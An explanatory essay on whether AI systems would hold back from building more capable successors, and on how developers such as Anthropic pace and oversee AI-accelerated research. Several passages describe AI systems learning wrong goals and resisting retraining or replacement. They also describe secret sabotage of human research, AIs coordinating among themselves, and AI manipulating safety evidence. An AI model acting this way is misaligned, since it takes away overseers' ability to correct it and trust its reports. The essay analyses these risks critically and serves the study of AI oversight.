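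An AI trained with a reward for making paper clips might learn to value bending metal instead, because bending earned the reward. If it trained a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. That would be an improvement as measured by the reward, but the successor would use metal for an activity the first AI doesn't value, and might destroy the first AI to get more metal. The first AI would therefore do better not to build the successor.

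Researchers have seen real systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in a setting with more chests than keys. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger of a better AI, improving AI, and aligning a better AI with its own goals.

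| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize first, then the others in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without pausing | High |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

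Salib thinks AI systems will find it easier to recognize the danger than to do AI research, and hardest to solve alignment. In 2024, GPT-4 could already explain the danger but wasn't very good at AI research. He therefore predicts that, if AI systems get to decide, progress will level off at roughly human ability, which would give people time to solve alignment before AI advances further. He adds that AI systems would probably solve alignment first only if it were easy, in which case people could solve it too.

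An AI might try to avoid the problem by copying itself instead of training something new. Salib replies that if its goal is for *it* to bend metal, each copy is a competitor. It could also run on faster hardware. He accepts that this is less risky for the AI but says that building the hardware would take many physical steps, which people might notice. Competition among AI systems might force them to improve themselves anyway, as it does with companies. Salib thinks they could cooperate better than people do, because they might be able to read each other's code and because few of them would be able to improve themselves at first.

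The most important objection to Salib's argument is in one of his footnotes. People might improve AI by using AI that has no understanding of its own goals, and Salib calls this a serious danger that his argument doesn't cover. It is closer to what companies do now. Models much stronger than GPT-4 help build their successors when staff ask them to, and at Anthropic progress has sped up instead of leveling off. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which is about AI that matches people at every mental task, but so far the companies' goals have mattered more than those of AI systems.

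Even if Salib is right, his conclusion is only partly reassuring. An AI that won't build a successor because its goals might be lost has the same reason to resist people who want to retrain or replace it. He suggests that such systems might secretly sabotage human research on better AI and counts this as possible protection for humanity, but people would then already have lost control of their own research.

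### What people can withhold

People can refuse to supply processors or data, to start a training run, to let a new model work on AI research, or to release it. A company can use these safeguards without understanding everything inside the model. But they don't give people complete control of the result, because a model's behavior during training can affect what it learns.

Anthropic has begun to use some of these powers. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used some of that time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, with an exception for safety work.

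Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once full self-improvement begins. A 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total, while a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would add about 12 to 18 months.

The short wait would matter more if generations became very quick, because it would allow at most 26 a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four. But as in Burtsev's model, a delay slows runaway growth without preventing it, and older models can continue the research during the wait.

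### Who reviews the work?

Withholding approval is useful only if people know when to do so, and knowing when to do so gets harder once AI produces more work than staff can review. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that faster progress also leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

AI can help with the review, as Claude already does at Anthropic, but a second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a person and an AI each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful changes get past both. If another copy of the same AI replaces the person and misses the same changes, 10% get through.

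The evidence about safety could become unreliable too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for catastrophic risks, warns that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. Reviewers would then have to consider whether AI had manipulated much of the key evidence. That is a good reason to keep some tests and records outside the control of the models they concern.

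### Anthropic's threshold

The policy treats AI-accelerated research as a threshold for stronger precautions. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company could also "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal pace, which would count if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

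Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If more processors and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, it is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the research is heading.

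Acting on expectations makes sense because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking they hadn't, according to Zinner. But outsiders can't check a forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

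For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behavior. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for signs of trouble, and publish risk reports that outside experts review. None of these measures requires it to train models more slowly. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development that earlier versions of the policy included. The company now argues that a pause by one developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including protection against misuse by a company's own chief executive, but won't commit to following them alone.

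According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in an earlier version of the filing that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a White House accord also advocates something like Anthropic's practice of giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Amodei wants binding laws that include a limit on the speed of self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposal would let regulators block a dangerous model's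 training, internal use or release. A qualified agency would decide how capable a model may become before its developer has to show matching progress on safety. Amodei suggests no specific limits, and they would be hard to set, given that Anthropic has failed to notice an acceleration in its own research.
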